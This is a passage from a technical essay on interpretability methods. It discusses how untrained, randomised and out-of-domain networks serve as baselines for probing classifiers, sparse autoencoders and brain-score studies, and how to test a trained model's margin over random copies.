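| Whether two adjacent words were swapped | 49.8 → 62.3 | 70.6 → 73.7 | 62.0 → 67.9 |
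| Whether a noun or verb was replaced | 51.1 → 52.0 | 73.3 → 73.2 | 61.4 → 66.1 |

On top-level phrases, the three trained encoders score within about four points of each other, but their gains over their untrained versions are 5.3, 10.1 and 30.1 points. The convolutional encoder has the largest gain and the lowest trained score. A large gain can mean only that the untrained encoder scored low, so comparing gains across architectures doesn't show which trained model encodes more information about the property.

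In the last row, the untrained LSTM with maximum pooling did as well as the trained one at detecting a replaced word, such as "a spoonful" in place of "a ploy". This is surprising because the task should require some sense of what is plausible. Averaged fastText vectors scored only 54.2%, so the word vectors don't explain the result by themselves. Conneau and colleagues attribute it to biases in the architecture. They also compared the untrained encoder's answers with human ones and found that it labelled 83% of the sentences as altered and made errors they couldn't make sense of. The probe may have found some regularity in how the altered sentences were made. If so, a score of 73% on this task is weak evidence of semantic knowledge for any encoder.

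*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* used random embeddings as well as random LSTM layers, and varied how many labelled sentences the probe received. The full set had about 50,000 sentences. These are accuracies at the first LSTM layer, in per cent, with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences as the target model:

| Probe training data | Parts of speech: untrained | Trained | Gain | Supertags: untrained | Trained | Gain |
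|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

The gain for parts of speech grows almost sevenfold between the rows, although both networks stay the same. According to the paper, this is because a probe on random layers memorises particular words and their neighbours together with the tags they had in training, which takes many examples. The untrained LSTM also beat every trained one when probes had to identify neighbouring words, which supports this explanation. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag, which scored 81.8% on parts of speech. Its random embeddings did better without the LSTM (79.1%), presumably because mixing in neighbours weakens the information about each word.

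The comparison shows what a probe can eventually extract when labels are plentiful and how easily the probe can extract it when labels are few, so no single row gives the true gain. It is better to report results for several numbers of labels, because reporting only one can make training look nearly irrelevant or decisive.

### ELMo with random layers

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) kept ELMo's trained word layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Their tasks ranged from labelling parts of speech to deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person. The average F1 score across tasks was 75.4 with the word layer alone and 84.4 with the full ELMo. The random layers also beat the word layer, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the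 full ELMo's improvement.

A second baseline makes that figure less impressive. With no contextual layers, a probe that could see the word layer one position to either side closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo, and one that could see two positions closed 79%. Much of what ELMo's layers add is therefore information about close neighbours, which the random layers provide less well than a small window trained on the task. The evidence that ELMo learns more than this comes from distant words. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, full ELMo scored only 7 points lower on words eight tokens apart than on adjacent words, while scores for the random layers and the windows fell rapidly with distance.

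Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire parse trees. Their probe learns a matrix B such that, for words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the parse tree

The researchers then build the tree that connects the words at the smallest total distance and measure the share of correct links. A probe on ELMo's word vectors got 26.8% of the links right. Adding a random bidirectional LSTM layer raised this to 59.8%, and using ELMo's trained first layer instead raised it to 77.0%. The random layer therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise and training for a third, almost the reverse of what Tenney and colleagues found for the same model. The tasks explain much of this difference, because word order predicts much of an English parse tree. Linking every word to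 the next one gets 48.9% of the links right, and Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the random layer mostly made simple changes to that chain.

BERT-large reached 82.5% in the same comparison, 22.7 points above the random layer. The random layer copies ELMo's architecture and uses ELMo's word vectors, so this gap doesn't measure BERT's gain over an untrained BERT, which might score higher or lower than the random layer.

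### Random versions of BERT

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, probed an untrained BERT. They looked for the smallest number of dimensions that kept a probe within five points of its best accuracy. Accuracy was much lower on the untrained model, although the difference was smaller for parts of speech and for finding the word on which each word depends. For parts of speech at the first layer, the probe needed 14 dimensions on the untrained model and 5 on the trained one. This fits with the fact that word vectors in an untrained text model are unrelated to each other, so a probe has to handle each word more or less individually.

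To test how probes succeed on random models, Acs and colleagues hid the two words on each side of the target word or shuffled the whole sentence. The random models' scores changed by less than one point, but the same changes lowered the trained models' scores. They concluded that probes on random models rely on word identity and hardly use order or context, and warned that such models can be misleading baselines.

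"Word identity" is an imprecise term here, because no target word occurred in both the training and the test data. But mBERT split the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe nearly always used the last piece. Many words can share an ending, so the probe could learn that a certain ending usually marks the past tense and apply this to a new verb. This is real morphological information, and it comes from the tokenizer and the labels.

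Because of the warning, Acs and colleagues decided not to use random models as baselines. That seems too strict, because a baseline is useful for showing how well a probe can do with simple cues. But their results do show that a random model shouldn't be the only baseline. A probe on mBERT's trained embedding layer scored about 80%, well above the 73.5% for the model with random layers on top, so the random layers made the embeddings harder to use. A small LSTM that read the sentence letter by letter, trained from scratch on the 2,000 examples for each task, averaged 85.0%, only 5.4 points below the trained mBERT.

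On some tasks, probes of a random network score at chance. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained small language models on formulas of propositional logic and probed whether two new formulas had the same truth value. One of their probes could weight all the positions in a formula, and they worried that it might learn the task by itself. That probe scored 100% on a trained left-to-right model and 49.9% on a random one. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied a transformer that reuses its layers and has to follow a chain of several links through a permutation. On an untrained copy, every probe scored within 0.008 of chance. These tasks depend on a computation over the whole input, so recognising individual symbols doesn't help much.

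When an untrained model scores at chance, it hardly matters whether a study subtracts that score from the trained model's or only checks that it is lower. Some studies, including *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024), only check. That paper probed eight language models on arguments about topics such as gun control, and used randomly initialised models to confirm that scores dropped significantly. This shows that training made a difference, but measuring its size requires a closely matched baseline.

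### Matching the two models

The initialisation should use the same scheme and scale as the target model's did before training. A plain layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and independent random weights with standard deviation σ multiplies the length of a typical vector by about σ√768, which is 0.55 for σ = 0.02 and 1.39 for σ = 0.05. After twelve such layers, the vector is about 1,200 times shorter with σ = 0.02 and 50 times longer with σ = 0.05. Residual connections and normalisation prevent such extremes in a transformer, but the scale still determines how much each random block adds to the vector passing through it, and so how much context reaches each position. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* drew the starting weights of its trained and untrained networks from the same range, −0.1 to 0.1. The orthonormal matrices in the ELMo experiment make a reasonable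 random encoder, but ELMo's training may not have started from anything like them.

Normalisation layers have weights too, so a copy that keeps the trained ones is only partly random. The trained and untrained activations also need the same preprocessing before they reach the probe. If the trained activations vary ten times as much as the untrained ones, a linear probe needs weights ten times larger on the untrained model for the same effect, which makes a standard penalty on squared weights a hundred times larger. Rescaling every feature to unit variance, with the variance computed on the training data separately for each model, removes this disadvantage.

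The measured gain from training can double depending on which untrained layer is the baseline. The language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 96.9% on parts of speech at its second layer, 6.4 points above the untrained second layer but only 3.2 above the untrained first layer. Comparing layers at the same depth shows how training changed that layer. To support a claim about the whole model, researchers should compare each network's best layer, chosen using data outside the final test.

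The trained and untrained models should use the same pooling, because a difference in pooling can look like a gain from training. In Conneau and colleagues' results, the trained LSTM with maximum pooling scores 22.1 points higher at detecting replaced words than the untrained one with last-state pooling. When both use the same pooling, the difference is −0.1 points. The vectors should also have the same dimension, as Wieting and Kiela advise. Hewitt and Manning did this by building their random layer with 1,024 units, the same number as ELMo.

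Probes on the trained model and the baseline need equal tuning as well as equal training data. If the researcher chooses the learning rate and penalty to suit the trained model and reuses them for the baseline, the baseline will score lower than it could. The researcher should search the same range of settings separately for each model.

Repeated runs should vary the network's random weights as well as the probe's. Wu and colleagues trained each probe with five seeds, which measures only how much the probe varies. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, two random networks differed by at most 0.2 points with all the labelled data, but by up to 1.1 points on supertags with 1% of it, so two draws may be enough for a large dataset but too few for a small one. Drawing more untrained networks takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how much the trained score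 would vary if someone repeated the pretraining, and most large models have only one pretraining run to probe.

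## Testing the margin over untrained networks

Untrained networks take little compute to create, so a study can probe a hundred of them and check whether the target model's score stands out from theirs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. These matches arose by chance because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

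The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a probe scored above chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. But probes usually score far above chance because the input reveals much of the answer, and the correction wouldn't help with that. To account for it, researchers need to know what random networks score.

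### Ranking the target among random copies

The researcher draws B randomised copies of the target model and runs the whole analysis on each, training a new probe every time on the same labelled data. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high as the target) / (B + 1)

If the target's score comes from the same distribution as the copies' scores, the target is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. With 20 copies, it has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. These are some of the possible results:

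| Copies that match or beat the target | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.059 |

With 20 untrained copies, the target has to score higher than all of them for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 100, it can score lower than up to four. The false positive rate at the 5% level is at most 5% for any number of copies B, so the test remains valid when B is small, though it is less sensitive.

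The added 1 counts the target as one of the networks in the ranking. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the unshuffled data to the set of shuffles has the same effect in tests that shuffle data. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from such tests are too low by about one divided by the number of shuffles. The error matters when B is small. With 20 copies, a researcher who forgets the 1 will call a result significant at the 5% level if at most one copy matches or beats the target, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, under the null hypothesis. Leaving out the 1 can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which stays at zero however many tests the researcher corrects for.

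Probing studies usually run many tests, one for each layer. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With twelve layers and 100 untrained copies, the smallest possible corrected value is 12 × 0.0099 = 0.119, so no layer can pass at the 5% level. A layer can pass only if there are at least 239 copies. Comparing only the score of each network's best layer needs fewer copies, because it takes one test and no correction.

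The null hypothesis is that the target's score is one more draw from the distribution that produced the copies' scores. This can be true even if the target scores above chance and its activations encode the property. For example, a target that scores 90% is consistent with the null hypothesis if random networks typically score 90%. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the trained weights give a higher score than random weights usually do, but not which part of training was responsible. Failing to reject it could mean that training added nothing, that the gain was small compared with the spread among the copies, or that the copies were already near the maximum score.

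The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain either. A target that beats all 100 copies gets p = 0.0099, whether it beats them by 20 points or by half a point. When two random LSTMs differ by 0.2 points, as they did on part-of-speech tagging with all the labelled data, even a trivial gain could pass the test. Studies should therefore report the gain next to the p-value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no dead-salmon results can remain when the copies have fully random weights. This is too strong. The test controls how often false discoveries occur, but a target that is itself random will still pass about 5% of the time at each layer.

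The paper also lists other null models and recommends that studies report which one they used. Some suit probing better than others. Shuffling the labels gives the ordinary permutation test, which an untrained network can easily pass because its activations are related to the labels. Partly trained checkpoints show what later training added, but checkpoints from one run resemble each other and are not independent draws, so the guarantee about false positives doesn't carry over. Rotating the activations by a random orthogonal matrix is useful for methods that read individual units, but a linear probe can undo the rotation, just as it can undo a reordering of the units, so every copy would tie with the target and p would be 1.

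### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies and ten-fold cross-validation. A twelve-layer model therefore requires fitting 12,000 probes per task on the copies alone.

In the first experiment, a linear probe classified IMDb reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. At the 5% level, this means that at least five of the random copies matched or beat the trained network at each layer. The gap between the trained and random networks widened in the later layers, so training may have had an effect there that the test was not sensitive enough to detect.

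Random networks can do well on this task because sentiment depends heavily on individual words, and the average of an untrained BERT's activations over a sentence is close to a compressed word count. A probe can learn from these averages that "awful" indicates a negative film review. This experiment therefore can't be used as evidence that trained BERT represents sentiment, though it doesn't rule that out.

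The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a corpus of news text. Accuracy on the trained BERT peaked in the middle layers, as it had in earlier work. Only these middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and the effect sizes were much smaller than when the baseline was always choosing the most common tag. Since each layer's p-value was at least 0.0099, a Bonferroni correction over the twelve layers would have left none significant.

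The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the word vectors, and random layers pass it on. The test measures how much the trained model adds. The paper suggests contrasting this task with one whose answer can't be read linearly from the words. The logic and permutation tasks on which probes of random networks scored at chance are roughly of this kind.

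The third experiment used Pythia-160m and a dataset of place names. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations, averaged over the tokens of its name. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. This time the baseline copies were only partly random, with trained embeddings and random transformer blocks.

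The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. The model therefore had a good deal of geographical information before any layer used context. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain.

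The comparison with random blocks doesn't fully support that conclusion. Random blocks damage the information in the embeddings, so trained blocks could beat them just by damaging it less. For example, a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would be well above the random blocks' 0.38 but still below the embeddings' 0.45. A difference of 25 standard deviations can also be small in R², because random copies that share the same embeddings can have very similar scores. Showing that the blocks add geographical information requires measuring how much their activations improve a probe that already has the embeddings.

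### What the activations add to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a way to measure this. Most studies subtract the baseline's score from the target's:

score(activations) − score(baseline)

Conditional probing instead gives one probe the baseline and the activations together, joined into a single long vector, and gives another probe the baseline with zeros in place of the activations:

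score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline and zeros)

The difference between the two methods is clearest in the paper's extreme case, where the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Suppose that in 100 words of text, 90 have their usual part of speech and 10 don't, like "love" used as a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. The word-identity baseline gets the 90 right. The activations encode the correct tags for the 10 unusual words and no information about the tags of the other 90. A probe on the activations alone gets the 10 right and has to guess the rest. If it always guesses the most common tag, and that is right for 18 of those 90, it scores 28.

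Subtraction gives 28 − 90 = −62, which suggests that the activations are nearly useless. Conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = +10, because the combined probe can use word identity by default and override it with the activations where they add information. Both results are correct, but subtraction compares the activations and the baseline as substitutes, while conditional probing measures what the activations add to the baseline.

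For the same reason, subtraction can give zero even when there has been a real change. A layer might lose some of the information in the baseline but gain an equal amount from context, leaving its score the same. Conditional probing doesn't penalise the layer for what it has lost.

Hewitt and colleagues connect both methods to a quantity called V-information. Here V is the set of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear softmax probes. The uncertainty that remains about the label Y after seeing activations R is the average loss of the best probe in the set:

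H_V(Y | R) = the smallest average of −log f(R)[Y] over all probes f in V

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The information that R adds to a baseline B is then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

If V contained every possible function, V-information would equal ordinary mutual information, which no network can increase. With a limited set of probes, a network can increase V-information by making a property easier for them to extract. BERT's activations can therefore be more useful to a probe than the sentence they came from, and a trained network's activations can be more useful than an untrained network's.

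The paper tested the method on ELMo, with the word layer as the baseline. These are the results in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

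For parts of speech, ELMo's second layer was 0.04 bits behind the first by subtraction but only 0.02 behind by conditional probing, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the word layer already had. This supports Hewitt and Liang's inference that a probe on ELMo's second layer relies on more than word identity. The effect was stronger in RoBERTa. By subtraction, part-of-speech information faded in the upper layers, but conditional probing showed that the part not available from the word layer lasted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the choice of method made no difference.

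In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower than the subtracted one, because the combined probe doesn't have to use the baseline's features. The sentiment result for layer 1 (0.17 against 0.18) breaks this rule, which gives an idea of the error in the estimates. A probe with twice as many inputs is harder to fit, especially when there are few labels.

A study could use an untrained network as the baseline in conditional probing. The result would measure the information that training made available and that random layers don't provide. However, the combined probe would have twice as many useful inputs as the baseline probe, and extra random features alone can raise a score. Replacing the zeros in the baseline probe's input with the activations of a second untrained network would make the comparison fairer. In the Pythia experiment, the natural baseline is the embedding layer. If a probe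 on the embeddings and the last layer together reached an R² clearly above 0.45, that would show that the transformer blocks had contributed something.

### Checking the method on a network that has learned nothing

The comparisons so far use untrained networks to estimate how much of a result to credit to training. Researchers also use untrained networks to check analysis methods that are supposed to reveal what a network has learned. They run the method on a network that has learned nothing and see whether they still find learned structure.

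These two uses need different evidence. To credit training with part of a score, a study needs a closely matched baseline and an estimate of the difference. To show that a kind of result isn't proof of learning, it needs only one random network that produces the same kind of result. A method that fails this check may still be useful, because a trained network may contain far more than the random one and the method may only lack a measure of the difference.

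Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, will stand for one recognisable concept. Since there can be hundreds of thousands of latents, a language model usually writes a description of each one. A model then uses each description to predict where the latent is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the interpretability score.

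Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new noise vector every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the method needs tokens to have consistent vectors. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

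The descriptions of random latents were easy to confirm because many of them responded to a single word. One latent at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9b responded to "trainers", whether the text was about shoes or tennis coaches. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low when the latent responds to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained model but not through those of the random versions. They claim only that the average interpretability score can't show whether sparse autoencoders find more in trained models.

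Heap and colleagues' results also support matching the scale of the random weights to that of the trained weights. Random models whose weight matrices had the same mean and variance as the trained ones behaved more like the trained model than the step 0 checkpoint did. The researchers suspect this is because the weights change greatly in size during training.

Flexible methods can fail the check more severely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher learns an invertible function, called an alignment map, that picks out the part of the activations corresponding to one of the algorithm's variables. Swapping that part between two inputs should then change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps that do.

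One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With an eight-layer non-linear alignment map, the score was close to 100% even on an untrained Pythia, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose with the model's performance on the task.

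Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable alignment map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always give different activations, which is almost surely true of transformers at initialisation. Another is that, for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough map can then compute the order of the names and write in activations that lead to the right answer. The same worry about probes led Hewitt and Liang to invent control tasks. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but the results on random Pythia models show that training can find one in practice, even for a network that doesn't solve the task.

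Some methods pass. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts using only the signs of the numbers in an activation vector. For a concept such as animals, let p⁺ be the share of animal words for which a given number is positive, and p⁻ the share among all other words in the vocabulary. The score for that number is

(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

which is 0.5 if its sign is unrelated to the concept and 1 if the sign separates animals perfectly. They count a concept as detectable if the score reaches 0.75. Their random-weight control gave these results for 175 concepts:

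| Model | Random score | Trained score | Concepts detectable with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 |

The low random scores make sense because related words have unrelated vectors before training, so their signs agree only by chance. The scores are still above 0.5 because the method picks the best of several thousand numbers, and some will match a concept by luck.

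Mistral's random score may be higher because its smaller vocabulary leaves fewer whole words for each concept. If a concept has twelve words, their random embeddings will all have the same sign in about one dimension in 2,048, and one such dimension is enough for a score of 0.75. Mistral's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so a concept with so few words would often be detectable by chance. Nalagatla and colleagues instead attribute the higher score to similarities between input embeddings, which they say a smaller vocabulary strengthens, but random embeddings have no such similarities.

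The control used one random copy of each model, so the Monte Carlo test could not give a p-value below 0.5 for any of them. The evidence that the method depends on training is the size of the gap and its presence in all three models.

A baseline can also randomize the analysis tool instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B) fully trained and restricted parts of the sparse autoencoder to random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. The probing gap was small, but full training gave significantly better scores in 21 of 30 probing comparisons.

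The restriction on one of the baselines was also looser than it sounds. Each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, which leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. But even if a completely random autoencoder matched a trained one, that would show only that these scores are a poor measure of what the autoencoder learned. It would not be evidence about what Gemma or Llama learned, because both language models were trained in every comparison.

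## Pretraining on other data as a baseline

A target model that beats a hundred untrained copies has gained something from training, but the gain may have little to do with speech. A network trained on birdsong, traffic and slamming doors also learns to separate frequencies, detect when a sound starts and stops, and discount background noise, all of which would help a phoneme probe. An untrained network has learned none of this, so researchers who subtract only its score attribute the entire gain to the speech in the target model's training data.

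An out-of-domain baseline, which shares the target model's architecture and objective but trains on data such as environmental sounds or music, separates the two. (For finer phonetic questions researchers also use speech in another language, and for text models they use scrambled or artificial text.) With this third network, the gain over untrained splits into two parts:

target − untrained = (out-of-domain − untrained) + (target − out-of-domain)

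The gain over an untrained network has two parts. The first is what training on other structured data achieves, and the second is the domain-specific gain. Suppose a probe scores 50% on an untrained network, 70% on one trained on environmental sounds and 80% on one trained on speech. Training on speech added 30 points, but 20 of them didn't require speech, so the domain-specific gain is 10 points. This gain can also be negative if the other data are better for learning the property.

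### Five hypotheses about speech in the brain

Millet and King (2021), in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, used a series of such comparisons to study how the human brain represents speech. They used fMRI scans of 102 Dutch speakers who each listened to 60 unrelated Dutch sentences. Their networks all had the same architecture, with three convolutional layers and a recurrent layer on top of a spectrogram. Some stayed untrained, some learned to classify acoustic scenes, and the rest learned to transcribe Dutch, English or Bengali. There were six networks of each of these five kinds, from different random seeds, for a total of 30.

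The five hypotheses run from the most general explanation of a similarity between network and brain to the most specific, and more than one can be true:

| Hypothesis: the similarity comes from | Comparison | Result, averaged over the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture (inductive bias) | Untrained networks against spectrogram features | Untrained higher |
| Experience of sound in general | Acoustic scenes against untrained | Scenes higher |
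| Experience of speech | Dutch or English against acoustic scenes | No significant difference (p = 0.2 for each) |
| Experience of similar phonemes | English against Bengali | English higher (p < 0.01) |
| Experience of the listener's language | Dutch against English | No significant difference (p = 0.22) |

Their measure, the brain score, is a close relative of the probe. An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen at thousands of points in the brain, called voxels, in this case once every two seconds. Blood oxygen lags several seconds behind neural activity, so Millet and King first delayed and smoothed the networks' activations to imitate the lag. For each voxel, they then fitted the weights w that minimise

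Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activation vector at time i, yᵢ is the recorded signal, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals on held-out sentences.

Unlike a linear phoneme probe, which predicts labels that somebody defined, the map predicts a voxel's signal, and nobody knows exactly what information that signal contains. Two networks can therefore get the same brain score for different reasons, and a fairly good score might reflect only the loudness of the recording. To guard against this, Millet and King gave the map spectrogram features together with the activations, then subtracted the score for the spectrogram features alone. This is close to the conditional probing that Hewitt and colleagues developed for text models.

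The untrained networks scored higher than the spectrogram features, and training on Dutch raised the score further at every layer except the first. Networks trained on speech and on acoustic scenes showed no overall difference, but their ranking varied by brain region. The scene networks scored higher than the Dutch and English ones in the primary and secondary auditory cortex. The Dutch networks scored higher than the scene networks in the temporoparietal junction, which takes part in later stages of speech processing (p < 0.015). Millet and King concluded that the brain starts with general representations of sound and builds speech-specific ones on top of them.

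Their evidence about phonemes has another possible explanation, which is that the Bengali networks may have predicted the brain less well because they had learned less. They got 85% of words wrong on their own test recordings, compared with 78% for the English networks and 59% for the Dutch ones, although word error rates are hard to compare across languages. The Bengali recordings also came from a different source, while the English and Dutch ones came from spoken Wikipedia articles.

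The comparison between speech and acoustic scenes has a more serious flaw. The scene networks trained on about 10 hours of sound and learned to put each clip in one of 80 classes. The speech networks trained on about 66 hours and learned to write out what they heard, character by character. The kind of sound, the amount of it and the training objective therefore all changed together. (Millet and King limited the scene data to 10 hours to avoid a larger set with unreliable labels.)

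The Dutch networks' advantage in the temporoparietal junction could come from training on speech, on more than six times as much audio, or on a task that involves spelling words. The scene networks' advantage in the auditory cortex is a little easier to interpret because they had much less data, but classifying whole clips may favor the features that the auditory cortex responds to. The overall tie is also uninformative, since scene networks trained on 66 hours of audio might have done better.

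### One objective for speech and other sounds

A self-supervised objective such as wav2vec 2.0's needs no labels, so the same objective can be used for any kind of sound. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain with self-supervised learning*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) used this to fix the earlier design. They trained four copies of wav2vec 2.0's base version, one each on English, French, Mandarin and non-speech sounds. The non-speech sounds came from AudioSet, a large labelled collection of everyday recordings. Each corpus had about 600 hours of audio, 80% of it for training. All four models had the same configuration and were trained for 400,000 updates, and a fifth model was left untrained.

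One of their tests measured how well the models tell speech sounds apart. In an ABX test, a listener hears three sounds, A, B and X, and decides whether X is more like A or B. A model's answer is whichever of A and B has activations closer to those of X. No probe is trained, so memorised labels can't raise the score. The test used about 6,000 triplets covering 508 pairs of English sounds and 524 pairs of French ones. 386 people also took it.

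The untrained and non-speech models had the lowest accuracy. The French model did better on French sounds than on English ones, and the English model did the reverse (p < 0.05). This crossover is good evidence that the language of the training data matters, because a better training corpus would have helped a model on both languages, and an easier set of sounds would have helped both models.

Evidence conflicts on how strong the language effect is. *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (Millet and Dunbar, 2022) found that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT seem to develop a space for speech sounds that isn't specific to a language. *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* (Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues) found an overall effect for Hindi and English, but the effect didn't resemble human perception on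 finer tests.

The ABX test also compared all the models at one layer, the fifth transformer layer (the twelfth counting the seven convolutional layers). When Millet and colleagues trained phoneme probes on the same models, the best layer was on average about the ninth for the untrained model, the eleventh for the French model, the fifteenth for the English model and the sixteenth for the non-speech model. Using one fixed layer therefore doesn't test every model at its best layer.

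For the brain scores, they used scans of 412 people listening to audiobooks in their own language. A "native" model is one trained on the listener's language. These are the scores for the English speakers in the larger of their two datasets:

| Model | Average over the cortex | Auditory cortex (Heschl's gyrus) | Superior temporal gyrus | Superior temporal sulcus | Inferior frontal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
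| Untrained | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Non-speech | 0.022 | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Non-native | 0.024 | 0.211 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| Native | 0.025 | 0.214 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Other listeners' brains | 0.117 | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.196 | 0.149 |

The last row shows how well the average brain activity of other people who heard the same story predicts a listener's own. This estimates the best possible score, given the noise in the scans. In the auditory cortex, the native model reached 74% of this estimate and the untrained model reached 67%.

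Across all 412 participants, the average score rose by 0.006 from the untrained model to the one trained on non-speech sounds, by 0.002 from there to the one trained on non-native speech, and by another 0.002 to the one trained on native speech. Training on the native language therefore raised the score by 0.010, and training on non-speech sounds alone produced about three fifths of that gain. Researchers with only an untrained baseline would have attributed the whole gain to speech.

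All three steps were consistent across participants, with p-values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³¹. But these p-values reflect the number of people, and there was only one model per corpus, so they can't show that a second English model would beat a second French one. This is a particular problem for the native-language step, because 351 of the 412 participants were English speakers. If the English model happened to be better in general, that would look like an advantage for native speech.

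In the same study, Millet and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 to recognise phonemes, using transcripts of the same 600 hours of speech. Its brain score was 0.002 lower than with the self-supervised objective, a difference as large as that between pretraining on non-speech sounds and on speech. In the 2021 design, a change of objective could therefore have hidden or imitated the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

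They also ran ordinary probes, using recordings of short English sentences. Training improved the prediction of all five properties they tested: the spectrogram, phonemes, word vectors, parts of speech and sentence vectors. The gains for the phoneme, word and sentence properties appeared to depend on whether the training data were speech and in which language, but the gain for the spectrogram did not appear to depend on either.

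### Equal training

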